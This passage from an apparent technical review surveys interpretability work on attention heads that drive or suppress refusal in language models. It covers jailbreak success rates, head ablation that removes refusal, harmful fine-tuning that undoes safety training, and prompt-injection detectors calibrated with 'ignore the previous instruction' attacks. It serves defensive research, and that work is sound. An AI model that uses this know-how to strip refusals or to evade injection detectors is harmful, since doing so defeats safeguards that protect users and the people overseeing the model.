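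$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_H}\big[-\log \pi_{\theta,\,0.5}(y\mid x)\big] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_B}\big[-\log \pi_{\theta,\,0}(y\mid x)\big]$$

$D_H$ contains 256 harmful instructions with the model's own original replies. $D_B$ contains harmless Alpaca instructions, also with the model's own replies, and uses no dropout, which helps preserve ordinary abilities.

After training, the harmful-response rate rose much more gradually as the researchers removed top-ranked heads. They show this only as curves and don't estimate how many heads now contribute to refusal. They also recomputed the refusal direction for each trained model, so the rise may be more gradual partly because the new ranking is worse at finding the relevant heads. The removal test also closely resembles the training, in which the model learned to refuse with half its heads missing.

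Resistance to jailbreaks is a more independent test. The table gives harmful-response rates before and after training for four attacks.

| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38% → 0.67% | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama-3 | 100% → 0% | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen | 100% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
| Qwen-2 | 100% → 0.67% | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% |

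The training had small side effects. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 1.2 percentage points, and refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests rose by two points in Llama-2 and fell slightly in the other three models. The results are impressive, but Huang and colleagues don't report a model trained on the same data without dropout, so the extra training on refusals may account for some of the improvement, whether or not safety behaviour spread to more heads.

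### Heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its reply, so researchers can follow refusal over time. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied ten such models, including QwQ, Phi-4-Reasoning and several smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained a linear probe on the last layer's residual stream at the final token before the reply. The positive examples were AdvBench prompts that the model had refused, and the negative examples were harmless prompts that it had answered from UltraChat, a conversation dataset. With 256 examples, the probe exceeded 95% validation accuracy.

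The researchers then applied the probe at every token position. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the chain of thought and levelled off near the level seen in well-aligned models. It then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, where a fixed template closes the thinking. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. It was steeper in deeper layers. Cutting the chain of thought short made the drop smaller and refusals more common. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did well on safety benchmarks, showed little or no drop.

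Yin, Leong and colleagues describe the plateau as an intention to refuse. But in the probe's training data, every refused prompt was harmful and every answered prompt was harmless, so a high score in the middle of the chain of thought may mean only that the model represents the request as harmful. The probe was also trained on vectors at the final position, so its scores at earlier positions are an extrapolation.

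To trace the drop to heads, the researchers fed each head's projected output at the cliff into the probe by itself:

$$s_c = w\cdot h_c + b$$

The probe's weight vector $w$ replaces the refusal direction here, and the score keeps its sign. The bias $b$ is the same for every head, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but a head that writes nothing scores $b$ instead of zero. Most heads had little effect. A small number had strongly negative scores, and the paper calls these refusal suppression heads.

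The study selected these heads using cut-offs of 1%, 3% and 10%, though it is unclear whether these are percentages of all heads or only of those identified as suppressing refusal. It used only the two smaller sets when generating text, because removing many heads can make the output collapse. Removing the 10% set more than doubled the probe's refusal score. Removing the 3% set brought the harmful-response rate below 10% in poorly aligned models. Before removal, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillations had harmful-response rates of 31.2% and 32.0% on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests.

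The fall in harmful replies is better evidence than the rise in the refusal score. The heads were selected because they lowered the probe's output, so removing them would be expected to raise that output whether or not the model's behaviour changed. However, the harmful-response rate also falls if removal makes replies incoherent. Yin, Leong and colleagues acknowledge that removing a head can disturb other abilities and that other components may compensate.

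They therefore turned to fine-tuning and chose training examples by the size of the drop. For each of 40,000 examples in WildJailbreak, a dataset of plain and disguised harmful requests, they subtracted the final refusal score from the plateau score, then kept the 700 examples with the largest difference. The table compares this selection with the full dataset and with 5,600 examples that a judge model selected. Each cell gives the result for the 8-billion-parameter model first and the 7-billion-parameter model second.

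| Training data | Harmful-response rate, JailbreakBench | Harmful-response rate, WildJailbreak | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% | 42.7% / 45.4% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% | 40.7% / 42.9% |
| 5,600 chosen by a judge model | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% | 40.8% / 43.7% |
| 700 with the largest drop | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% | 41.7% / 44.7% |

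The 700 examples gave most of the safety benefit and reduced reasoning ability less. But the advantage of selecting by the cliff is uncertain without a comparison against 700 random examples.

Other papers have also found heads that reduce refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined hazardous questions that models refuse in open-ended form but answer as multiple choice. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the heads that select the answer letter partly restored refusal. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) instead found heads that support refusal when a reasoning model skips its chain of thought and leaves the thinking span empty. These heads attend strongly to the empty span on harmful prompts, and removing them reduced refusals significantly more than removing random heads.

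### What a head does through later layers

A projection score counts only what a head writes along the refusal direction. The invented head from the beginning read theft-related information at "steal" and wrote 3.15 into the second slot at "car". If the refusal direction is that second slot, (0, 1), and an earlier head supplied the 1 in the first slot at "steal", then the earlier head's output, (1, 0), has a projection score of zero. But the later head multiplies that 1 by 4 and gives "steal" 0.665 of its attention, so 2.66 of the 3.15 depends on the earlier head.

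Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, tried to count such indirect writing by carrying the refusal direction backwards through the weights of later heads:

$$r^{(l-1)} = \sum_c W_{V,c}^{\top} W_{O,c}^{\top}\, r^{(l)}$$

The sum runs over the heads in layer $l$. In the example, this turns (0, 1) into (4, 0), and the earlier head now scores 4. This exceeds its true effect of 2.66 because the formula leaves out attention weights. The formula also leaves out layer normalisation, feed-forward networks and, as printed, the direct path along the residual stream. *First Token Matters* (2026) instead estimates how much each head's connections to later attention modules affect refusal and adds up the positive estimates.

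Later heads can also erase what earlier heads write. In a four-layer model, *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) found that six of the eight heads in one layer together removed about 90% of an earlier head's output. Preventing those six heads from reading that output stopped most of the erasure. Heads A and B could have this relationship, since B's −1.8 would cancel 90% of A's +2.0. Removing A would then leave B with nothing to erase, and the total would fall from 0.5 to 0.3, not to −1.5.

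Even the sign of a component's contribution may not predict the effect of erasing it. Siu and colleagues found two feed-forward networks in Qwen3-4B that wrote against the refusal direction. Erasing their output along that direction should have made refusals more common, but leaving them out of the erased components lowered the harmful-response rate by around ten percentage points. This may be because the contribution was a difference between two averages, so a component that writes towards refusal on all prompts still gets a negative score if it writes more on harmless ones.

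Normalisation also affects the comparison. Dividing by $\lVert r\rVert$ changes no ranking, but layer normalisation rescales the residual stream before it enters each module. A contribution of 2.0 is 20% of the length of a vector of length 10 but 5% of one of length 40, so contributions with equal scores on different prompts or in different layers may have unequal effects. Yin, Han and Li also adjust for differences in scale between heads by subtracting each head's average score on harmless prompts and dividing by its standard deviation on those prompts. This favours heads whose scores vary little on harmless prompts, even if their scores change by less. For example, a head that moves from 0 to 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 3, while one that moves from −0.7 to +0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 2.

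### Faults in the direction

Any error in the refusal direction affects every head's score. If the harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic, as those from AdvBench and Alpaca do, the direction may combine refusal with topic. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, the first controlling refusal and the second recording the topic, and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Adding this direction would still cause refusals, but a head that writes only topic, (0, 2), would score 1.6, higher than the 1.2 for a head that writes only refusal, (2, 0).

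Matching the prompts more closely reduces this problem. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of prompts in which each harmful request has a control with nearly the same wording but a harmless target. They kept only sets in which all six of their models refused the harmful request and answered the control. Topic and format should then largely cancel out, but harm and refusal still coincide in every pair, so the resulting direction cannot separate them.

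Where researchers estimate the direction also matters. For Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a direction estimated from the attention module's output worked as a defence against attacks, while one estimated from the accumulated residual stream did not. When the direction was held fixed, applying it at one of these places rather than the other made no detectable difference. A ranking of heads could therefore change with where the direction is estimated, even if the model, prompts and scoring formula stay the same.

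## Measuring where a head attends

Attention metrics use the weights with which a head averages its value vectors, which are computed before the head output that probes and projection scores use. These metrics need no trained classifier or refusal direction. Because the weights at any position sum to 1 in every head and layer, they also avoid the differences in scale that complicate projection scores.

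### Shares, ratios, entropy and sinks

The simplest metric is attention share, the sum of a head's weights on a chosen span of tokens. If $A^{(c)}_{ij}$ is the weight that head $c$ at position $i$ gives to position $j$, the head's share on an instruction $I$ is

$$S_c(I) = \sum_{j \in I} A^{(c)}_{ij}$$

Position $i$ is usually the last prompt token.

Many heads put much of their weight on an attention sink, a token (often the first) that receives a lot of attention whatever its content. A head can therefore have a low share on the instruction simply because the sink takes most of its weight. The instruction-to-data ratio leaves the sink out and compares the instruction only with the untrusted data $D$. Gupta and Tembey use this form, in which the tiny constant prevents division by zero:

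$$\rho_c = \frac{S_c(I)}{S_c(I) + S_c(D) + 10^{-8}}$$

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weight:

$$E_c = -\sum_{j \le i} A^{(c)}_{ij} \ln A^{(c)}_{ij}$$

The entropy is 0 when one token receives all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\ln i$, when all $i$ tokens receive equal weight. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a head gives 0.60 of its attention to the start token, 0.24 to the developer's instruction and 0.16 to the data. When an attacker plants an instruction in the data, the weights change to 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. The table treats each span as a single item and adds a third case, in which the head moves weight to the start token instead of the data.

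| Case | Start, instruction, data | Share on instruction | Instruction-to-data ratio | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60, 0.24, 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Weight moves to the data | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Weight moves to the start token | 0.80, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The share falls by at least half in both cases, so it doesn't show whether weight moved to the data or to the sink. The ratio changes only when weight moves to the data. Entropy barely changes when this happens, because it doesn't depend on which span holds the weight. However, the ratio doesn't measure how much weight the two spans receive in total. A head with a weight of 0.990 on the sink and weights of 0.006 and 0.004 on the two spans also has a ratio of 0.60.

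Entropy over individual tokens also depends on span length. If the instruction has 10 tokens, the data has 100, and the head spreads its weight evenly within each, the shift towards the data raises entropy from 2.23 to 2.51 nats.

Sink-based metrics measure the weight on the sink itself. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, define the sink as the token $k$ that receives the most attention in total, summed over all heads and all other positions. In a text of $T$ tokens, a head's sink value is the average weight that the other tokens give to this one:

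$$\alpha_c = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i \neq k} A^{(c)}_{ik}$$

Entropy and sink value, unlike the share and the ratio, can be computed without marking which tokens are the instruction and which are the data.

### Attention Tracker

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) used attention share to detect prompt injection. When a prompt to Llama-3-8B contained an injected instruction, certain heads at the last token attended less to the original instruction and more to the injected one. The researchers call this the distraction effect. The share on the original instruction, summed over all heads, was lower for types of attack that succeeded more often.

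The method finds the relevant heads with a small artificial dataset. The instruction is to say a random word, and the data is 30 random sentences written by GPT-4. Hung and colleagues made 30 attack versions by adding a command to ignore the previous instruction and say a random word. They then recorded the share of each head's attention from the last token that went to the original instruction.

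For each head, let $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ be the mean and standard deviation of this share on the normal prompts, and $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ the same for the attack prompts. The method keeps the head if

$$\mu_N - k\sigma_N > \mu_A + k\sigma_A$$

with $k = 4$ by default. In other words, the gap between the means must exceed four times the sum of the standard deviations. A head with means of 0.40 and 0.15 and standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03 passes, because its gap of 0.25 exceeds 0.20. A head with means of 0.60 and 0.25 and standard deviations of 0.05 fails, because 0.35 is less than 0.40. Like Zheng and colleagues' two-example filter, the rule can prefer a steady head to one with a larger change.

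To test a new prompt, the detector averages the share on the instruction over the set $H$ of selected heads:

$$\text{focus score} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c \in H} S_c(I)$$

A score below a chosen threshold signals an attack. Since the attention weights are available as soon as the model has read the prompt, the system can reject the input before the model replies.

Hung and colleagues measure detection by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random attack a more suspicious score than a random normal prompt. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows how $k$ affected detection with Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, on deepset, a public collection of prompt injections. The head counts are calculated from rounded percentages.

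| Value of $k$ | Approximate number of heads kept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1,024 | 0.821 |
| 0 | 855 | 0.824 |
| 1 | 438 | 0.825 |
| 2 | 106 | 0.906 |
| 3 | 22 | 0.985 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.986 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.869 |

Selecting heads clearly helps, but the default setting selects only about three, so the detector is sensitive to the cut-off. Hung and colleagues compared these settings on the dataset they used for their main results, which would favour the default if they had tuned it there. This is a minor concern because $k = 3$ gives a nearly identical result.

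### Do the selected heads transfer?

The main tests used five open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. One dataset, Open-Prompt-Injection, combines five tasks, including spam detection and grammar correction, with four kinds of attack. The naive attack adds the injected instruction to the data. The escape attack puts special characters, such as a line break, before the instruction. The ignore attack tells the model to disregard its original task, and the combined attack uses several of these techniques together.

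Calibration used only an ignore attack to select the heads, yet the detector's average AUROC on this benchmark was 1.00 for four models and 0.99 for the fifth. With averages that high, the detector is unlikely to regularly miss any one kind of attack. On deepset, its AUROC ranged from 0.97 to 0.99. Two classifiers trained on large collections of injections were less consistent across the datasets. Protect AI's detector scored 0.69 on Open-Prompt-Injection and 0.90 on deepset, while Meta's Prompt-Guard scored 0.97 and 0.75, respectively.

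For Qwen2, Hung and colleagues also mapped each head's average change in attention on the calibration sentences and on both datasets. The size of the changes varied, but the same heads stood out in all three maps. The comparison is visual and covers only one model, and they do not report how many of the top heads the maps share.

The deepset examples come without a developer's instruction, so the researchers gave each one the instruction "Say xxxxxx". This makes the test similar to the calibration, which used almost the same instruction. They also tried other texts as the instruction on a small Qwen2 model. "Say xxxxxx" gave the highest AUROC, 0.979, and the lowest was 0.893. The meaningless string "asfdsasd" gave 0.967, and "today is tuesday" gave 0.965.

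Neither of those texts asks the model to do anything, so the injected command had no original task to compete with. The selected heads may simply attend more to commands in the data and less to whatever comes before them. That would be enough for a detector, but it weakens Hung and colleagues' explanation that attacks work by drawing attention away from the original instruction, which the model then neglects. They did not test this explanation by changing any head's attention.

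Length could also contribute, because adding an attack gives a head more tokens to attend to. Hung and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B with data of different lengths and found that the focus score fell only slightly as the data got longer.

Gupta and Tembey applied the same selection rule to two other models, keeping 19 heads in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 12 in Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. To score new prompts, they used the instruction-to-data ratio instead of the share. Their version separated successful attacks from harmless prompts better than it separated failed attacks from harmless prompts.

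### Sink divergence and harmful fine-tuning

*Surgery* uses attention sinks to study a different threat. Some companies let customers fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's refusals. Liu and colleagues wanted to know which heads take part in this change.

They compared each head's sink value on two sets of texts. Both contain harmful prompts, but one pairs them with harmful answers, $X_m$, and the other with refusals, $X_r$. The difference is the head's sink divergence:

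$$d_c = \alpha_c(X_m) - \alpha_c(X_r)$$

A positive value means the head gives the sink more attention when the answer is harmful. In the models studied, roughly half the heads had positive values and half negative. Liu and colleagues propose that heads with positive values learn harmful patterns during fine-tuning, while those with negative values sustain refusal.

Part of their evidence is that the number of positive heads rises with the amount of harmful training data. When they fine-tuned models under Lisa, an existing defence, increasing the harmful portion of the data from 10% to 40% raised the harmful-response rate from 14.8% to 20.1%. Increasing the harmful portion from zero to half raised the number of positive heads from 553 to 580. They infer a causal connection, but more harmful data could separately raise both the harmful-response rate and the number of positive heads, and 27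 heads is a small change in a model with 1,024.

A removal test is more informative. Liu and colleagues set the outputs of heads from each group to zero after fine-tuning. In most of the paper, they report that disabling positive heads made the model less harmful and disabling negative heads made it more harmful, but one sentence states the reverse, apparently by mistake. If the more frequent account is right, the result is hard to attribute to general damage, which should change harmfulness in the same direction for both groups.

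It is less clear why the sign should work. A positive head attends more to the sink when the answer is harmful, so it takes in less of the other tokens. It is therefore odd to describe it as a head that learns harmful patterns. Liu and colleagues interpret higher sink values on refusals as an indication that heads retain refusal-related information, but they don't show what the heads move from the sink or from any other token.

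Text length can also affect the sign. A head that always spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it gives the first token a weight of $1/i$ at position $i$, so its average weight on that token is lower in longer texts. If the refusal texts had 50 tokens and the harmful ones 200, its sink values would be 0.071 and 0.025. Its sink divergence would be about −0.047, which would place it in the group said to sustain refusal, even though its attention doesn't depend on what the text says. The sign also doesn't distinguish a head with a divergence just above zero from one far above it.

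### Training heads towards a negative sign

Liu and colleagues turned the hypothesis into a defence by adding a penalty to fine-tuning. With $f(w)$ for the usual loss on the customer's data, $w$ for the model's weights and $|\mathcal{H}|$ for the number of heads, training minimises

$$f(w) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{c} \max(0, d_c)$$

Each training step uses a batch of the customer's data, a batch of harmful answers and a batch of refusals. The last two serve only to calculate each head's sink divergence, and the penalty applies only to heads whose divergence is positive.

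In the main test, the customer's data consisted of 1,000 examples. About 90% came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the rest were harmful. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning, Surgery, and whichever of six other defences worked best for each model.

| Model | Harmful-response rate: ordinary | Best other defence | Surgery | GSM8K accuracy: ordinary → Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
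| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 27.6% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 64.7% → 68.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 27.3% | 9.5% | 8.2% | 77.0% → 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 27.3% | 17.2% | 11.3% | 90.7% → 89.7% |

Surgery also reduced harmful responses on two other sets of harmful requests. Llama-3's harmful-response rate fell from 28.75% with ordinary fine-tuning to 9.5% with Surgery on HarmBench, and from 30.91% to 12.95% on SORRY-Bench. A stronger penalty generally helped Llama-3 more. The rate was 25.0% with $\lambda$ at 0.1, 10.7% at 10, and 8.9% at the default of 300.

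These are good results for a penalty that uses only attention weights and never directly trains the model to write refusals, but they are weaker evidence about particular heads. When the customer's data contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning still gave a harmful-response rate of 15.1%, and Surgery reduced it to 5.5%. The method evidently does more than stop heads from learning harmful patterns in that data. Surgery also left more than 96% of heads with a negative sign, so the experiment changed attention across nearly the whole network and could not isolate the heads that mattered.

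### Comparing sinks with head outputs

Liu and colleagues also tested a metric built from what each head outputs. For $N$ pairs, let $c_h(x'_n)$ be head $h$'s activation on a harmful prompt with a harmful answer and $c_h(x''_n)$ its activation on a harmful prompt with a refusal. They define harmful divergence as

$$k_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\lVert c_h(x'_n)\rVert - \lVert c_h(x''_n)\rVert\Big)$$

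This compares only the lengths of the vectors. A head that outputs (3, 0) for harmful answers and (−3, 0) for refusals would score zero, although a linear probe could separate the two perfectly.

Harmful divergence also divides the model's 1,024 heads roughly in half, but it puts 508 of them in a different group than sink divergence does. Two unrelated metrics that each divided the heads evenly would differ on about 512 on average, so knowing a head's sign on one metric barely helps predict its sign on the other. The paper draws a weaker conclusion, that the metrics are not completely identical.

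Even so, training against harmful divergence also made the models safer. At its best setting for each model, the output-based version had a harmful-response rate of 9.4% for Llama-3 and 11.6% for Gemma-2, compared with 8.9% and 8.2% for Surgery. The difference for Llama-3 is five answers on a test of 1,000 prompts. Surgery had a clearer advantage on Gemma-2, but its GSM8K accuracy there was 77.1%, compared with 81.0% for the output-based version.

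The paper attributes Surgery's advantage to separating the heads better. After training, only 30 heads in Llama-3 and 26 in Gemma-2 still had positive sink divergence, while 166 and 85 still had positive harmful divergence. But this may show only that sink divergence is easier to train below zero. If two nearly unrelated ways of dividing the heads both lead to safer models, the gain probably doesn't depend on identifying the right heads. Training the network to process harmful answers and refusals differently may be enough.

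### Entropy in safe and unsafe answers

*The Side Effects of Being Smart* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used attention entropy to study models as they generate text. Its benchmark contains 2,676 tasks, each with a harmful request hidden in the relationship between two to four images. In one kind of task, the model sees the beginning and end of a harmful process and must work out what happened in between.

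The researchers measured entropy in four vision-language models at each token of the answer. For answer token $r$ in layer $l$, which has $H$ heads, they averaged over the heads:

$$\bar{E}_r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{c=1}^{H} E_{c,r}$$

They divided each answer into segments of about equal length, averaged the metric within each segment, and subtracted the mean for unsafe answers from the mean for safe ones. A positive difference means attention was more concentrated in unsafe answers.

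In the two chat models, the difference was positive across many layers. In the two reasoning models, it was positive mainly in the early segments, which roughly correspond to the chain of thought. Neither pattern appeared when the harmful request was hidden in a single image. Chen and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational, but suggest that models near the limits of their ability may focus on solving the puzzle and neglect safety.

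Because the metric averages over heads, it can locate layers and stages of the answer but not individual heads. If one head's entropy rises from 0.5 to 1.5 while another's falls from 1.5 to 0.5, the average stays at 1.0. Finding candidate heads would require keeping each head's entropy, which the calculation already produces.

Answer length could explain some of the difference. Each new token can attend to all the earlier ones, so entropy tends to be higher in longer answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, unsafe answers to the multi-image tasks averaged 639 tokens and safe ones 811. Chen and colleagues excluded answers under 1,000 characters and argue that the remaining differences in length are too small and inconsistent to explain the whole pattern. The results for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking support this argument, because its unsafe and safe answers averaged 2,487 and 2,480 tokens and their entropy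 still differed in the early segments. However, the two groups of answers also came from different tasks, and tasks with more images give a model more to attend to.

### Why weight is not influence

A head's output depends on value vectors as well as attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector. In the notation used here, the contribution of token $j$ to the head's output after projection has length

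$$\lVert A_{ij} W_O v_j \rVert = A_{ij}\lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

In the earlier example, the injection leaves weights of 0.60 on the start token, 0.10 on the instruction and 0.30 on the data. If each span has a single projected value vector, with lengths of 0.1, 4 and 1 respectively, the contributions are 0.06, 0.40 and 0.30. The instruction contributes the most, although the data receives three times as much attention, and the start token contributes the least despite receiving most of the weight.

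Length alone does not settle the matter either, since two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. For refusal, it is possible to be more specific. The projection score from the previous section divides exactly by source token:

$$h_c \cdot \hat r = \sum_{j \le i} A^{(c)}_{ij}\,(W_O v_j)\cdot \hat r$$

Each term measures how much the head writes along the refusal direction because of what it reads at position $j$. The term reflects both where the head attends and what it moves, but has the same limits as any projection score.

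There is a further complication in deeper layers, where a token's vector no longer describes that token alone. In the example from the start, the invented head copies information from "steal" to the position of "car". A later head that attends only to "car" would still receive information about "steal". In the same way, a head that attends to the developer's instruction may be reading something that earlier heads placed there. (It cannot be information from data that comes later in the prompt.)

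Two recent studies found little connection between attention and behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why models sometimes use a word that the prompt tells them to avoid. In the cases where most failures occurred, the average share of attention on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The share on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. The paper concludes that attention weights indicate routing but do not directly indicate how the model uses information. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of inserted text in 36 matched cases. Only one kind affected what the model did, and it was not the kind that received the most attention.

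Both studies averaged attention over heads, so they could have missed a few heads that did behave differently. This is plausible because Hung and colleagues' detector improved from an AUROC of 0.821 with all heads to 0.986 with about three. Results for average attention therefore can't rule out useful individual heads or identify which ones they are.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

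Researchers debated what attention weights can explain before anyone used them to study safety in chat models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights in models for a range of language tasks were often uncorrelated with gradient-based importance, which measures how much a small change to each input would affect the prediction. They could also replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get an equivalent prediction. They argued that if several incompatible attention patterns lead to the same prediction, none of them can be treated as the reason for it.

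For example, the invented head's values for "steal", "a" and "car" are 4, 0 and 2, and its weights of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245 give an output of 3.15. Weights of 0.7875, 0.2125 and 0 give the same output. A reader would conclude from the original weights that "car" mattered, but from the replacement weights that it didn't.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had separated the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. A real model cannot choose each weight freely. At "car", the invented head's query and keys always give "car" more weight than "a", so the head could never produce the replacement pattern on this prompt. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only one possible. When they used the replacement weights to guide a simple diagnostic network, the weights performed poorly, which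 suggests that the learned weights carried information that the replacements lacked. They concluded that the earlier work had not disproved that attention is useful as an explanation, which is a weaker claim than that attention does explain predictions.

Later work began to combine attention with other measurements. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith removed input tokens and observed how soon the model's decision changed. Ranking tokens by attention combined with its gradient predicted their importance better than ranking by attention alone.

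For safety heads, the dispute matters most when a researcher moves from detecting attacks to explaining them. Attention Tracker requires only a reliable difference in attention between normal prompts and attacks, and Jain and Wallace's results don't undermine that. The claim that attacks succeed because attention shifts needs more evidence. The shift might cause the model to follow the injection, or something earlier in the network might cause both. Holding the attention weights at their normal values during an attack would help distinguish these possibilities.

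### Marking the spans and obtaining the weights

Calculating the share and the ratio requires knowing exactly which tokens belong to the instruction and which to the data. Gupta and Tembey put every prompt into a fixed template, calculated the boundaries from known positions in the template, and checked that the resulting tokens matched the intended text. This is practical when a developer controls the format. It is harder when an agent gathers text from several tools and a document may contain instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. Someone then has to decide which text counts as trusted before either metric can be calculated.

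The attention weights can also be hard to obtain. Users of closed models generally have no access to them, as Hung and colleagues acknowledge. Even for open models, fast attention code usually doesn't return them. Gupta and Tembey had to run Attention Tracker with "eager" attention, a plain implementation that returns the full matrix of weights, while the other four detection methods they tested could use faster code. Hung and colleagues say that ordinary inference provides the focus score without extra work, but this is true only if the software already exposes the weights.

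Some metrics take more computation than others. A full attention matrix for an 8,000-token prompt has 64 million entries per head, almost half of which are zero because tokens cannot attend to later ones. The sink value uses weights from every position. The share and the ratio at the last token need only one row of 8,000 entries, which a developer could compute on its own using that token's query and the stored keys.

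Some newer models have no such weights in most of their layers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a hybrid that uses full attention in only ten of its 40 layers, so Gupta and Tembey had to choose their 19 heads from those ten. A component in the other 30 layers might matter just as much to prompt injection, but Attention Tracker cannot score it.

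## Training sparse probes on attention measurements

Attention Tracker tests each head separately, then averages the heads that pass. A linear probe can weigh all the heads together if an attention metric first reduces each one to a single number. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, so each prompt becomes a list of 1,152 numbers, and the probe learns a weight for each. *AlignSentinel* (2026) describes a detector of this kind that uses each head's average attention between the input and the instruction. The paper argues that Attention Tracker's averaging discards much of the information in the attention patterns.

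Ordinary training would give nearly every head some weight, so it would not narrow down the candidates. A penalty on non-zero weights can set most weights to exactly zero, so training the probe also selects the heads.

### How the penalty selects heads

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, applied this method to prompt injection. Their measurement is the instruction-to-data ratio at the last prompt token, which they call the attention competition ratio. The probe is a logistic classifier like the earlier ones, except that its inputs are the ratios of all the heads. With $w_c$ for the weight on head $c$, training minimises

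$$\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda\Big[\alpha\sum_c |w_c| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_c w_c^2\Big]$$

The first term is the usual loss, summed over the training prompts. The rest is the elastic-net penalty, where $\lambda$ sets the overall strength and $\alpha$ sets the mix of its two parts. Qin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9.

The absolute-value part of the penalty sets some weights to exactly zero. Raising a weight from 0 to a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ adds $\lambda\alpha\varepsilon$ to the penalty, so a head gets a nonzero weight only if that lowers the loss by more than $\lambda\alpha\varepsilon$. The squared part adds an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible near zero, so by itself it shrinks weights without setting any to zero.

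*Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) gives a formula for the elastic net's weights in linear regression with uncorrelated inputs. In one of the paper's settings, a weight that would be 3 without a penalty shrinks to 1, and a weight of 0.8 becomes 0. The squared penalty alone would shrink them to 1.5 and 0.4.

Qin and colleagues also rescale each head's ratio to the same spread before training. Otherwise, a head whose ratio varies little would need a larger weight to have the same effect, and so would incur a larger penalty.

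### Predicting whether the model will obey

A defence that rejects every prompt containing an injection also rejects prompts that the model would have handled correctly. Qin and colleagues therefore trained two probes. They trained the existence probe on clean prompts and attacks to estimate whether a prompt contains an injection. They trained the breach probe only on attacks, some of which succeeded, to estimate whether the model will follow the injection. If both estimates exceed their thresholds, the system rejects the prompt before the model replies.

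The experiments covered six open-weight models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four tasks: sentiment classification, translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. Each task had 2,000 clean prompts and 2,000 attacks, and each combination of model and task had its own pair of probes. The attacks told the model to output a fixed phrase, such as "purple elephant dancing", so a simple rule could check whether the model had obeyed. Each task's instruction had six versions, with progressively more protection against injection.

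The injections were easy to detect. The existence probe and Attention Tracker both had an AUROC of 1.000 on every model and task. In a few cases, the probe was better at a fixed threshold. On sentiment classification with Mistral-Nemo, for example, Attention Tracker missed 10.8% of injections and the probe missed none.

Qin and colleagues also trained existence probes on one kind of attack at a time. On Qwen3-8B, each probe perfectly separated the other five kinds from clean prompts. However, every attack ended with the same request to output nothing else, so the six kinds were more alike than their names suggest.

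Predicting obedience was harder and more useful. The table shows the full system's results for Qwen3-8B on sentiment classification, with 500 attacks on each version of the instruction. The counts in the last column are calculated from percentages.

| Protection added to the instruction | Attacks the model resisted | Resisted attacks the system rejected | Successful attacks the system let through |
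|---|---|---|---|
| None | 322 | 12.4% | 8 of 178 |
| Instruction moved to the system message | 235 | 8.9% | 19 of 265 |
| Tags around the data | 457 | 9.2% | 9 of 43 |
| Cue for the answer after the data | 450 | 6.2% | 6 of 50 |
| Task repeated after the data | 500 | 0.2% | None succeeded |
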